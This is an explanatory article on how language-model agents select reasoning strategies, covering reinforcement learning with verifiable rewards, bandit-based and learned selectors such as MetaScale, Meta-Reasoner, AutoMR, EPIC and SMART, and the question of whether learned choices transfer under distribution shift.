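# How language-model agents learn to choose reasoning strategies, and whether those strategies hold outside their training

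## What does it mean for a language model to learn how to reason?

Besides learning to solve problems, language models can learn how to approach them, such as whether to work backward from the goal, split a problem into cases, test candidates one after another, or drop a failing approach and start again. Much of the research on how models learn to choose an approach dates from 2025 and 2026. Researchers train a model, usually by reinforcement learning, until it handles one collection of problems well, and then test whether its habits also work on other kinds of problems. The habits sometimes fail to carry over, partly because of how training assigns rewards and partly because of which problems the training set contains.

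### Models, agents and checked answers

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. To write, the model samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results to it, in a loop that doesn't need a person to steer each step. A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer.

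In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The checker can be a unit test, a theorem prover or a comparison with a known answer. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the score. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains that when the checker returns only 1 or 0, the average reward equals the probability of solving the problem in a single attempt. That average does not indicate how the model reached its answers.

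Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. It samples a group of attempts at one problem and scores each attempt against the group. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the score, known as the advantage, of attempt *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{SD}}$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward in the group and SD is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose six of eight attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, and training raises or lowers each attempt's probability accordingly. (Other terms in the objective limit how far one update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference copy.) If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Self-Distilled Reasoner*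 (2026) lists this as one weakness of the method. Another is that the signal is coarse. The score covers the whole attempt, so the sentence that set the approach and the arithmetic that followed receive the same score.

### Solving a problem and deciding how to solve it

Suppose a function doubles each digit in a string and keeps only the last digit of each result, and the task is to find the strings it turns into 64. One way is to work backward. A 6 comes from a 3 or an 8, and a 4 comes from a 2 or a 7, so the answers are 32, 37, 82 and 87. Another way is to test 00, 01, 02 and so on until enough of them fit. A checker would accept the answers from either method. With two digits, the difference in work is small, since testing takes at most a hundred trials and working backward takes two short deductions. With six digits, testing takes up to a million trials and working backward takes six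 deductions. This function is invented, but *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses puzzles of the same form in its experiments, and calls working backward derivation and testing strings in turn enumeration.

Derivation and enumeration are strategies, meaning general approaches that apply to many problems. A stance is a strategy put into words before the work begins. For example, "undo the rule one digit at a time" and "try candidates until enough of them fit" are two stances toward the same puzzle. Papers use various names for stances, including meta-thought, mindset, style and mode. The selector is the part of the system that chooses which strategy to use on a given problem. It may be a separate program, a second model, or just the opening sentence of the model's own chain of thought.

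A model can fail the six-digit puzzle because it makes a mistake while undoing the rule, or because it starts enumerating possibilities and runs out of room. More practice at undoing the rule helps only if the model tries to undo it. Some evidence also suggests that a bad start is hard to correct. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite work by Luo and colleagues in which models that committed to a poor approach lost nearly 20% of their performance, and later checking seldom corrected the mistake. Oh and Gobet propose adding a monitoring step before the model writes anything, but they report no experiments testing it.

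The separation has a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be the problem, *s* the strategy and *y* the answer. The selector draws a strategy with probability σ(*s* | *x*), and the model then draws an answer with probability π(*y* | *x*, *s*). The chance of any given answer is the sum over strategies:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s \sigma(s \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, s)$$

Training looks for the selector and the solver that give the highest expected reward, less cost, over a distribution *D* of tasks:

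$$\max_{\sigma,\,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s)}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,s,y)\big]$$

Here *R* is the checker's result, *C* measures the resources the attempt uses (tokens, tool calls and time), and λ sets the weight on each unit of *C*. Plain RLVR is the case where λ = 0.

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model for each of the two stages. One reads a problem and proposes an "abstraction", a short text of advice, and the other uses the advice to solve the problem. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, and the proposer's reward is the solver's average success rate. The advice can contain facts, such as a useful lemma, as well as procedures, so it is somewhat broader than a stance. More often a single network does both jobs. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), the model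 writes a reasoning trace and then an answer, and the checker compares only the answer with the reference. The model chooses its strategy somewhere within the trace, so that choice is rewarded only through the final answer.

Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues for training language models that takes into account how much computation their reasoning uses. The reward is the amount by which a chain of thought raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. Models trained on this reward wrote short chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

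The proportions of problems in *D* matter because real selectors learn from limited samples and generalise from rough resemblances. If a kind of problem is rare in *D*, mistakes on it have little effect on the average. The proportions would make no difference to a selector that could tell every problem apart and had unlimited experience with each, because the best strategy for a given problem is the same however often it turns up.

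### The inner loop and the outer loop

Meta-learning means learning from many tasks how to handle a new one. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the example of a biologist who has discovered an insect species, measured three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. The inner loop uses these measurements to improve the prediction. The outer loop runs over many species. For each one, a network reads a few lengths and predicts another length from the same species, and training adjusts the network's weights according to the error. After training, the network can learn about a new species by reading its measurements, with no further change to the weights, and its predictions come close to those of Bayesian inference.

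The network's predictions reflect what the outer loop has taught it about the training species. In the example, species average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals within a species vary with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best prediction for the fourth specimen is then about 13.8 cm, a little below the 14.3 cm average of the first three, because most species are smaller than this one appears to be. Adjusting toward 10 cm helps with species like those in training, but on an island of giant insects averaging 25 cm, the same network would wrongly keep adjusting its predictions toward 10 cm.

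A language-model agent's inner loop is what happens between receiving a task and finishing it. Failed attempts, tool outputs and error messages accumulate in the text that the model reads, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term in-context learning for the simplest case, in which the model learns what to do from a few examples in the prompt. The outer loop is the reinforcement learning that changes the weights over many tasks. Ordinary RLVR gives the model one attempt per problem, so there is little inner loop to improve, unless one counts the corrections that the model makes within a single chain of thought.

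Oh and Gobet distinguish meta-reasoning, which concerns how to spend limited time and effort within a task, from meta-learning, which concerns how to make better use of experience across tasks. Choosing derivation for the digit puzzle is meta-reasoning. Getting better at such choices over thousands of puzzles is meta-learning, and it requires an outer loop.

### Earlier work on choosing a method

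Computer scientists studied the problem of selecting algorithms long before language models existed. Rice gave the classic statement in 1976, and *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) restates it as the task of constructing a selector that assigns each problem instance an algorithm from a given set, so that overall performance on a given measure is as good as possible. The paper compares selectors with the single best solver, which is the algorithm that performs best overall, and the virtual best solver, a hypothetical selector that always picks the best algorithm for each instance. The gap between the two is the most that selection can gain, and leading selectors for combinatorial problems have closed between 25% and 96% of it. The gain is large where the algorithms have complementary strengths and some quick-to-compute feature of an instance predicts which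 algorithm suits it.

Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, carried this idea over to people, and Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, developed it into a general theory. They define the value of applying strategy *s* to problem *x* as the expected utility of the result minus the price of the time it takes:

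$$\mathrm{VOC}(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid x, s] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T \mid x, s]$$

Lieder and Griffiths define an environment by how often different problems occur in it. The ideal selector maps a problem's visible features to the strategy with the highest average value in that environment. This is nearly the training objective above, with a person in place of the model. Because a full cost-benefit analysis would usually take longer than solving the problem, they propose that people learn from experience to predict each strategy's accuracy and running time from the problem's features, then use those predictions to choose. In their theory, choices are also partly random, so people keep trying uncertain strategies long enough to learn about them.

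Older theories held that people learn which strategy works best on average. Lieder and Griffiths tested these against the new theory by teaching 100 online participants two ways of putting a list of numbers in order. Cocktail sort is quick on short or nearly sorted lists and very slow on long reversed ones, while merge sort's running time hardly depends on the initial order. Participants practised both on lists of 4 to 32 numbers and then chose a method for lists of up to 64. They picked merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster, and for only 30% of the long, nearly sorted lists, where it was slower. Overall, 83% of participants adapted their choices in this way, compared with 70.5% of simulated learners under the new theory, so people if anything adapt more often than the theory predicts. Simulated learners that tracked only average success kept choosing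 cocktail sort, which had been faster on most of the practice lists, even on the lists where it was worst.

The experiment's instructions forced every participant to practise both methods, whereas a model trained with RLVR learns only from the strategies it happens to sample. If it rarely tries a strategy, it has little evidence of when that strategy would have helped.

### Kinds of shift

Problems are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if their source differs in some stated way. That difference is called a distribution shift. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines a generalizable agent as one that keeps performing well across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those absent from its fine-tuning. The goal is clear, but the definition groups together changes that place quite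 different demands on a selector.

- The mix of known problem types can change. Every strategy works as well as before on every type, but a type that was rare in training becomes common in use.
- The instances can become harder. Pang and Wang trained a model on puzzles with outputs of four to six characters and two requested solutions, and tested it on outputs of six to ten characters and on requests for three to six solutions. A strategy that was affordable on small instances may become hopeless on large ones. Shorter problems can cause trouble too: *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a model, trained on two-step letter transformations, that padded a one-step problem to the length of two.
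- The problem types can be new. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent operates through text. The agent trains on tasks such as cleaning and heating objects, and the test adds tasks that training left out, such as cooling them.
- The tools or the environment can be new. *DIVE* (2026) separates unseen tools, unseen combinations of tools, new formats for calling them and new systems in which the calls run.

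Changes of the last sort tend to compound. A classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next, but an agent that misreads a request may call the wrong tool, receive a kind of error message it never saw in training, and have to choose its next step from there. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) calls these cascading shifts. Experiments also mix the categories. The hardest test in Pang and Wang's study uses functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, and the training set contained no such functions, so size alone does not explain a low score there.

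Transfer is any change in performance on tasks outside the training set, and negative transfer is a drop in that performance. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training problems for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. In strategy collapse, by contrast, the model uses an effective strategy in training but switches to a worse one when conditions differ from those in training.

### A worked example

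A hypothetical example shows how a change in the mix of problem types can lower performance even when nothing else changes. There are two types of problem and two strategies. Strategy A solves 90% of type 1 problems and 40% of type 2. Strategy B solves 50% of type 1 and 80% of type 2. Type 1 makes up 90% of the problems in training but only 20% in use.

| | Always A | Always B | Selector right 9 times in 10 | Perfect selection |
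|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (90% type 1) | 85% | 53% | 85% | 89% |
| Use (20% type 1) | 50% | 74% | 78% | 82% |

In training, a model that always uses A scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. Perfect selection would score 89%, so learning to tell the two types of problem apart adds at most 4 points. In use, always using A scores 50% and perfect selection scores 82%. The gap grows to 32 points even though neither strategy has become less accurate on either type. It grows because A scores 40 points lower than B on type 2 problems, and the share of those problems has risen from 10% to 80%.

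In use, B is what Kerschke and colleagues call the single best solver, at 74%. Someone who knew that the mix had changed could recover 24 of the 32 points without a selector, by switching the default from A to B. Only the other 8 points require telling the types apart.

As the third column of the table shows, a selector that identifies the type correctly nine times in ten scores exactly 85% in training, the same as always using A. If reading the problem for clues uses any tokens and the objective penalizes token use, that selector scores worse than the fixed habit. Training therefore gives a model almost no incentive to learn to tell the types apart, which would bring no advantage over the fixed habit for much of the time the model was improving. In use, the same imperfect selector would beat the fixed habit by 28 points.

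## How can an agent choose or write a strategy without retraining the model?

The simplest way is to prompt the model to choose a strategy. In 2024 Gao and colleagues introduced Meta-Reasoning Prompting, which gives a model a list of known methods, asks it to pick one for each problem, and has it solve the problem that way. The list includes chain of thought and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer (Zhang, Wang and Yao, 2025, *Searching Meta Reasoning Skeleton to Guide LLM Reasoning*). *Chain of Mindset* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) groups Meta-Reasoning Prompting with Buffer of Thoughts, also from 2024, because both settle on a way of reasoning at the start and cannot change it when an intermediate result shows that another would work better. Later systems choose by trial and error, choose again at every step, or train a small separate network to choose.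 All of them leave the language model's weights unchanged, unlike methods that use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to choose.

### Can a model follow a strategy it is given?

A list of strategies is useful only if the model follows the one chosen. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (July 2025). One of their two puzzle sets, TruthQuest, has 2,400 puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. They wrote prompts for four strategies. In supposition following, the model assumes that one person is truthful, traces the consequences, and tries the alternative if it reaches a contradiction. In chain construction, it derives one implication after another from the statements. The compound and concatenation strategies are two ways of merging several statements into one conclusion. The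 researchers then read 100 answers per prompt from each of two models, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and labelled the strategies they found.

When the prompt named no strategy, Phi-4 used supposition following in 88% of its answers and chain construction in 12%. When asked to use chain construction, it did so in 61% of answers. Asking for concatenation raised its use from 17% to 55%, though the smaller model reached only 32%. A prompt can therefore greatly change how often these models use a strategy, but for two of the four strategies, Phi-4 still didn't use the one requested in about four answers out of ten.

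Naming a strategy in the prompt barely changed Phi-4's accuracy on TruthQuest, which was 47.2% without a named strategy and between 45.1% and 49.0% with one. Yet Phi-4 solved 82.9% of the puzzles with at least one of the four strategy prompts. Zhang and colleagues call this figure the oracle accuracy and interpret it as the potential gain from choosing strategies well. The gap was smaller on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house, where accuracy was 27.3% with the best single prompt and 37.7% for the oracle.

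Some of that gap is luck, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness, and four attempts with the same prompt would also solve more puzzles than one. If Phi-4's four attempts had succeeded independently at the rates in the study, at least one would have been right on 92% of TruthQuest puzzles, more than the oracle's 82.9%. Real attempts are not independent, since some puzzles are harder than others. Still, the oracle figure combines the benefit of choosing better with the benefit of extra tries, and separating them would require four samples of a single prompt.

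The same researchers also ran all four strategies and then picked an answer. They tried picking by majority vote, by the model's confidence in its own tokens, and by a second model that judged the reasoning in chunks of about 100 words. No method was best in every case, but the vote tended to beat token confidence, and the judging model modestly beat the vote in most cases while requiring more generation. Picking afterwards avoids having to predict which strategy will work, but the system has to run every strategy on every problem.

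### Trying several stances on one problem

A bandit algorithm allocates its attempts more selectively. The name comes from a gambler who must divide a limited number of pulls between slot machines that have paid well and machines that are still largely untested. *MetaScale* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats each stance, which it calls a meta-thought, as a machine. A meta-thought consists of a role for the model to adopt and a procedure to follow. For a request to write a folk tune, the role might be a music teacher, and the procedure might begin with a melody typical of the genre.

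1. It builds a pool of stances for the problem. The model writes some itself. The system also retrieves the eight most similar tasks from a collection of chatbot conversations and asks the model to extract the thinking behind their solutions and adapt it.
2. The bandit picks a stance, and the model answers the problem with it. A reward model, which is a separate network that estimates the quality of a response, scores the answer.
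3. At regular intervals, the system shows the model the best stances so far and asks for improved combinations, which join the pool. Ordinary genetic algorithms cut and splice their candidates, but Liu and colleagues found that doing this to text often produced nonsense.
4. When the budget runs out, after as many as 128 answers, the system returns the answer with the highest score.

In step 2, the bandit follows the upper-confidence-bound rule, which picks the stance *M* with the highest value of

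$$\mu_M + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_M}}$$

Here μ<sub>M</sub> is the stance's average reward so far, *N<sub>M</sub>* is the number of times the system has tried it, and *t* is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus for stances with few tries, and β sets its size.

Suppose the pool for the six-digit puzzle from the previous section holds three stances. Stance A is to undo the rule one digit at a time, B is to deduce the outer digits and test the middle ones, and C is to test candidates in order. Rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 1. The system has tried each stance once, with rewards of 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. The next three rounds could go like this (the rewards are invented):

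| Round | Attempts so far | A | B | C | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.70 + 1.05 = **1.75** | 0.60 + 1.05 = 1.65 | 0.30 + 1.05 = 1.35 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 + 0.83 = 1.43 | 0.60 + 1.18 = **1.78** | 0.30 + 1.18 = 1.48 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50 | 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 | 0.30 + 1.27 = **1.57** | C | 0.2 |

In round 1 the bonuses are equal, so the system picks A, which has the best average. A low reward then cuts A's average to 0.6, and A's bonus shrinks because the system has tried it twice. By round 3, C has the highest total despite having the lowest average, because the system has tried it only once. A second poor reward lowers C's total to 1.20, so the system returns to A in round 4.

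Liu and colleagues compared MetaScale with best-of-N sampling, which draws the same number of answers from one fixed prompt and has the same reward model pick one. This comes close to comparing MetaScale with a single strategy at equal compute, but it leaves out the calls MetaScale uses to write and evolve the stances. With GPT-4o, MetaScale scored 78.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subjects, and best-of-N with chain of thought scored 73.4%. Both scored 95.3% on grade-school mathematics. Each test used only 64 questions, so the MMLU-Pro lead was three questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, MetaScale also led by three questions on MMLU-Pro and tied in mathematics. Evolving the pool of stances instead of keeping the initial one changed these scores by one or two questions, and lowered one of them.

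The researchers also ran the full Arena-Hard benchmark, a set of difficult user requests for which a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's. After an adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o's win rate was 71.0% with a single answer, 71.4% with MetaScale and eight answers, and 80.1% with MetaScale and 128 answers. Much of the benefit requires many samples. The system also relies on its reward model throughout, with no separate signal of whether an answer is correct. If the reward model scores polished wrong answers above correct ones, the bandit will more often select the stances that produce them.

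### Changing course during the work

MetaScale keeps one stance for the whole of an answer. Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reasoner*, have the selector step in while the model is still working. After each step of reasoning, the model writes a short progress report, and an embedding model converts the report into a list of numbers, *x<sub>t</sub>*. A contextual bandit, which takes the current situation into account as well as past rewards, then chooses an instruction. It may tell the model to continue, to backtrack to the point of an error, to restart with a different approach, to split the task into smaller ones, or to verify a doubtful step. The model writes its next step accordingly, a judge model scores the progress, and the score updates the bandit. The selection rule, LinUCB, is

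$$s_t = \arg\max_{s}\left[x_t^\top \hat{\theta}_s + c\sqrt{x_t^\top A_s^{-1} x_t}\right]$$

The first term predicts the reward of strategy *s* from the report, using weights θ̂<sub>s</sub> that the bandit learns separately for each strategy. The second term, weighted by *c*, is again a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix *A<sub>s</sub>* records the reports on which the bandit has already tried *s*, so the bonus is large when the current report is unlike them. "Restart" can therefore have a high predicted reward after a report of circular reasoning and a low one after a report of steady progress, whereas MetaScale's plain averages don't depend on the report.

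On the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o-mini solved 89% of problems with Meta-Reasoner, compared with 4% using a single chain of thought and 49% using the best of 100 chains. When Sui and colleagues removed the bandit and let a language model name the next strategy directly, accuracy was still 82%, so most of the gain comes from other parts of the system. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, the bandit raised accuracy from 80.7% to 84.1%. Adding the bandit increased running time by less than 3% on both benchmarks, so the differences of 7 and 3 points are a fair estimate of its contribution at nearly equal compute. They don't show whether the system outperforms its best single strategy.

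Meta-Reasoner can also write new strategies as it works. Its accuracy on the Game of 24 was 65% with a fixed list of three strategies, 72% with a fixed list of five, and 89% with a list that grew to 14. This suggests that the freedom to write strategies matters more than skill in choosing among a few. However, an appendix reports 89.0% for a version described as using the fixed list, which contradicts the lower figures. The token counts also call for caution, because the paper lists the same average of 1,728.9 tokens per problem for Meta-Reasoner on five different models, and separate measurements would be very unlikely to match exactly.

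Two other groups rebuilt Meta-Reasoner as a baseline for their own systems and got opposite results. Zhang, Wang and Yao found no public code, so they worked from the paper's description and ran it on Qwen2.5-3B with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It scored 65.4% on the MATH-500 mathematics test, above chain of thought at 61.6%. Jiang and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-VL-32B, where it averaged 37.3% over six benchmarks, far below chain of thought at 57.4%. Two of those benchmarks use images, which Meta-Reasoner was not built to handle, but it also scored lower than chain of thought on the other four. A competing group's reconstruction is weak evidence against a method, but the disagreement suggests that the gains depend on the model or on implementation details.

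Zhang, Wang and Yao's own system, AutoMR, arranges reasoning as a graph. The first node is the question, each later node is a reasoning step, and labeled arrows show which earlier nodes a step builds on and how. The possible labels are next, reflect, explore, decompose, summarize, recall and answer. Before each new step, a small network goes through all the earlier nodes and decides whether to draw an arrow from each one and, if so, which label to give it. The prompts for the chosen labels then guide the model's next step, or, if there are no arrows, the model gives its final answer. A step could, for example, reflect on the previous deduction while also recalling a result from an abandoned branch, which a simple chain or tree cannot represent. A graph of ten nodes takes 45 such choices, but they add little computation because the network reads activations that the language model has already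 produced.

AutoMR trains the small network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It takes eight questions at a time and samples 16 graphs for each. The language model only supplies the attempts at answering them.

The experiments include an unusually direct comparison with a single strategy. Zhang and colleagues trained a second version that uses one graph for every question, under the same limit of 1,024 tokens. The full system beat it by 5.5 to 13 points:

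| Test and model | One graph for all questions | Whole graph chosen before reasoning | Graph extended during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.2% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| MMLU-Pro science, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.3% | 45.7% | 48.9% |
| MMLU-Pro science, Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9% | 47.1% | 49.4% |

However, the shared graph was not a strong baseline. On MATH-500, it did no better than ordinary chain of thought with Qwen and only slightly better with Llama. The researchers sampled only one graph from the learned distribution, so a better fixed graph may well exist. AutoMR's advantage also shrinks as the token budget grows, since a model that can try several approaches has less need to pick the right one early. On Qwen3-8B, AutoMR raised MATH-500 accuracy by 4.4 points with a budget of 2,000 tokens and by 1.2 points with 128,000.

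Chain of Mindset, a system by Jiang and colleagues, uses no training. A controlling model, the meta-agent, chooses among four "mindsets" and can revise its plan after each result. The spatial mindset draws or edits a picture, the convergent one makes a single focused derivation, the divergent one explores two to five approaches separately, and the algorithmic one writes and runs code. A filter called the context gate gives each mindset only the relevant history and returns a summary to the meta-agent. In one example, the system estimates how long the Sun's arms would be if the Sun were a head. It draws a body to find the ratio of arm to head, decides whether "head size" means radius or diameter, and then calculates the length.

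On Qwen3-VL-32B, Chain of Mindset averaged 63.3% over six benchmarks in mathematics, code, science and visual reasoning, compared with 58.3% for Meta-Reasoning Prompting. ReAct, an agent method with the same code and image tools but no choice of mindsets, scored 56.4%, so access to tools does not explain the lead. However, Chain of Mindset used about 28,400 tokens per problem, well above single-pass methods, and Jiang and colleagues do not compare the methods at equal compute.

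Other tests removed one component at a time. Removing any one mindset lowered the score by between 2.5 and 5.2 points on average, while removing the context gate lowered it by 8.2. Controlling what the modules read seems to matter more than having any particular module. On estimation problems like the one about the Sun, removing the convergent mindset raised the score by 1.8 points. None of these tests replaced the meta-agent's choices with a random or fixed order, so they do not isolate the benefit of choosing well.

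### Choosing before the work begins

Systems that choose as they go can use what the model has found so far, but they have to start working before they learn anything. Choosing from the question alone is cheaper, and it can also prevent a particular kind of waste. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove that more samples can make a majority vote worse. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that one sample gives the right answer and *p<sub>k</sub>* the probability of some wrong answer that is more common. The probability that a vote over *N* samples picks the right answer is then at most

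$$e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}$$

If the right answer comes up 20% of the time and one wrong answer 50%, the chance that a vote among the samples picks the right answer is at most 34% with 16 samples and about 1% with 64. More samples only make the wrong answer more likely to win, so it is better to use the extra compute on a different method.

Their system, EPIC, is a separately trained matcher of questions and methods. A "method" here is a complete procedure for producing an answer, specified by the model, the way of sampling or searching, the number of samples and the rule for combining them. It is therefore not a stance, since no text tells the model how to think. To make training data, Nguyen and colleagues run every method on every training question and record its accuracy *a* and its token cost *c*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The utility of a method on a question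 is

$$u = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)(1-c)$$

The user sets λ according to how much accuracy matters relative to cost. Suppose a single quick answer is right 60% of the time at a cost of 0.05, and a tree search is right 80% of the time at a cost of 1. The search has the higher utility when λ = 0.9 (0.72 against 0.635), but the quick answer does when λ = 0.8 (0.67 against 0.64).

EPIC then learns a vector for each method and a small network that maps each question to a vector of the same length. Training pulls a question's vector toward that of the method with the highest utility and away from the others. An extra term uses bounds like the one above to relate methods that differ only in their number of samples, which reduces the number of training examples needed. For a new question, EPIC picks the method whose vector is most similar to the question's, before the language model writes anything.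 On MATH, a set of competition problems, Nguyen and colleagues report that EPIC matches the accuracy of individual methods with 75% fewer tokens. This result does not show how many points of accuracy EPIC would gain with the same number of tokens.

How much a selector loses by deciding so early depends on the problem and the model. In the AutoMR experiments, fixing the whole graph before reasoning lowered the score by 0.2 points on MATH-500 with Llama and by 2.3 to 3.4 points in the other three cases. Using one graph for all questions lowered scores much more, so the question alone provided most of the useful information. *Zero-Step Thinking*, an October 2025 study, reported less encouraging results for a related decision, whether a model should reason at length or answer briefly. Making that choice before any reasoning was harder than deciding when to stop a chain of thought already under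 way, when the selector can also use the partial reasoning.

### What carries over to the next problem

The five systems differ in how much they keep once a problem is finished.

| System | What it learns | Problems used for tuning | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaScale | The average reward of each stance | None | Nothing; each problem gets a new pool |
| Meta-Reasoner | Weights that predict each strategy's reward from a progress report | 50 for the Game of 24, 30 for TheoremQA, 30 for SciBench (university science) | The weights |
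| AutoMR | A small network that labels the arrows | 5,053 for mathematics, 70 for MMLU-Pro | The network |
| Chain of Mindset | Nothing | None | Its fixed prompts |
| EPIC | Vectors for methods and a network that places questions among them | Questions with known answers, each run with every method | The vectors and the network |

The entry for Meta-Reasoner follows the paper's description of training. However, the paper's pseudocode resets the bandit at the start of each run, so it is somewhat unclear how much the method keeps from one run to the next in practice.

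MetaScale retains nothing between problems, so a poor strategy preference developed on one problem cannot carry over to the next. But it must also repeat the full exploration every time, even on the hundredth problem of the same kind. The systems with lasting parameters avoid this repetition, but their choices reflect the problems used for tuning. They could therefore do badly if the mix of problem types changes, as in the previous section's worked example.

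The experiments offer little evidence on this risk. EPIC was tested only on mathematics. AutoMR's mathematical selector, tuned on MATH, also did well on problems from other sources, including harder ones. On a set of Olympiad problems, it scored 30.4% with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 26.2% for chain of thought. But those are still mathematics problems, and the researchers tuned AutoMR separately for MMLU-Pro instead of testing the mathematical selector on it. MetaScale and Chain of Mindset were tested on a broad range of benchmarks, but neither has a tuning set, so their results show how widely their prompts apply but not whether a learned selector transfers.

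Only Meta-Reasoner was tested on a clearly different type of task. Sui and colleagues tuned it on mathematics and science, then applied it to creative writing, where the model must write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 10. Meta-Reasoner averaged 7.68, well above chain of thought at 6.93, but a plain prompt followed by rounds of revision scored 7.67. Sui and colleagues do not mention any tuning on writing tasks, and they did not test a version with an untrained bandit. The result shows that the loop of reports and instructions can run on a new kind of task without doing harm, but the choices learned from mathematics may have contributed nothing to the score.

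## How is the choice of strategy trained into a model?

The systems in the previous section choose strategies for a language model whose weights stay fixed. Researchers can instead train the choice of strategy into the model that solves the problem, or into a second model that guides it. This is difficult because a program can check an answer but not whether, for example, working backward was the right way to begin. Researchers therefore have to infer good choices from which attempts succeed.

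### Learning from the attempt that worked

*SMART* (Liu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the developers of MetaScale) trained models to begin with the strategy they would otherwise have found only after failing. It treats strategy choice as a Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts in steps, where each action changes the situation it faces next. Here the situation is the problem plus any attempts so far, the action is a choice of strategy, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model has three strategies: chain of thought, least-to-most (splitting the problem into smaller questions and answering them in turn) and program of thought (writing a Python program that calculates the answer).

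1. The model picks a strategy and uses it to solve a training problem.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model picks a different strategy and tries again.
3. When an attempt succeeds, the system records the problem and the successful strategy as if the model had chosen that strategy first.
4. The system trains the model on these records, and the whole cycle repeats.

In one example, Gemma 7B wrote a program that subtracted some lost video games at the wrong point in the calculation, then reached the right answer with chain of thought. After five rounds of training, it began that problem with chain of thought. If *s*\* is the strategy that eventually worked on problem *x*, and σ is the selector, training maximizes

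$$\sum_{(x,\,s^*)} \log \sigma(s^* \mid x)$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemma's accuracy on the first attempt rose to 55.6%, from 40.4% with its best prompted strategy before training. Mistral 7B went from 56.9% to 67.9%, and Qwen2 7B from 81.9% to 85.2%. Much of this improvement comes from the model learning from its own correct solutions rather than from choosing a strategy. When Liu and colleagues made the trained Gemma use chain of thought on every problem, it scored 49.7%, so the freedom to choose added about 6 points. Those 6 points may not all come from matching strategies to problems, because over the five rounds Gemma moved steadily toward program of thought, the strategy that improved the most. The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, a trained model that always writes programs.

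The recorded strategies are also noisy labels. A second attempt helps even when the strategy stays the same. Starting from chain of thought, Gemma went from 40.0% to 44.6% when it retried its failures with the same strategy, and to 49.4% when it switched. About half of the improvement therefore comes from trying again, but SMART attributes all of it to the new strategy. On an easy problem that any strategy would solve, the record contains whichever one the model tried first, so training reinforces the model's existing tendency. Rarely useful options are hard to learn this way. Adding a fourth option, answering very simple questions with no intermediate reasoning, lowered performance because the training data was so unevenly distributed.

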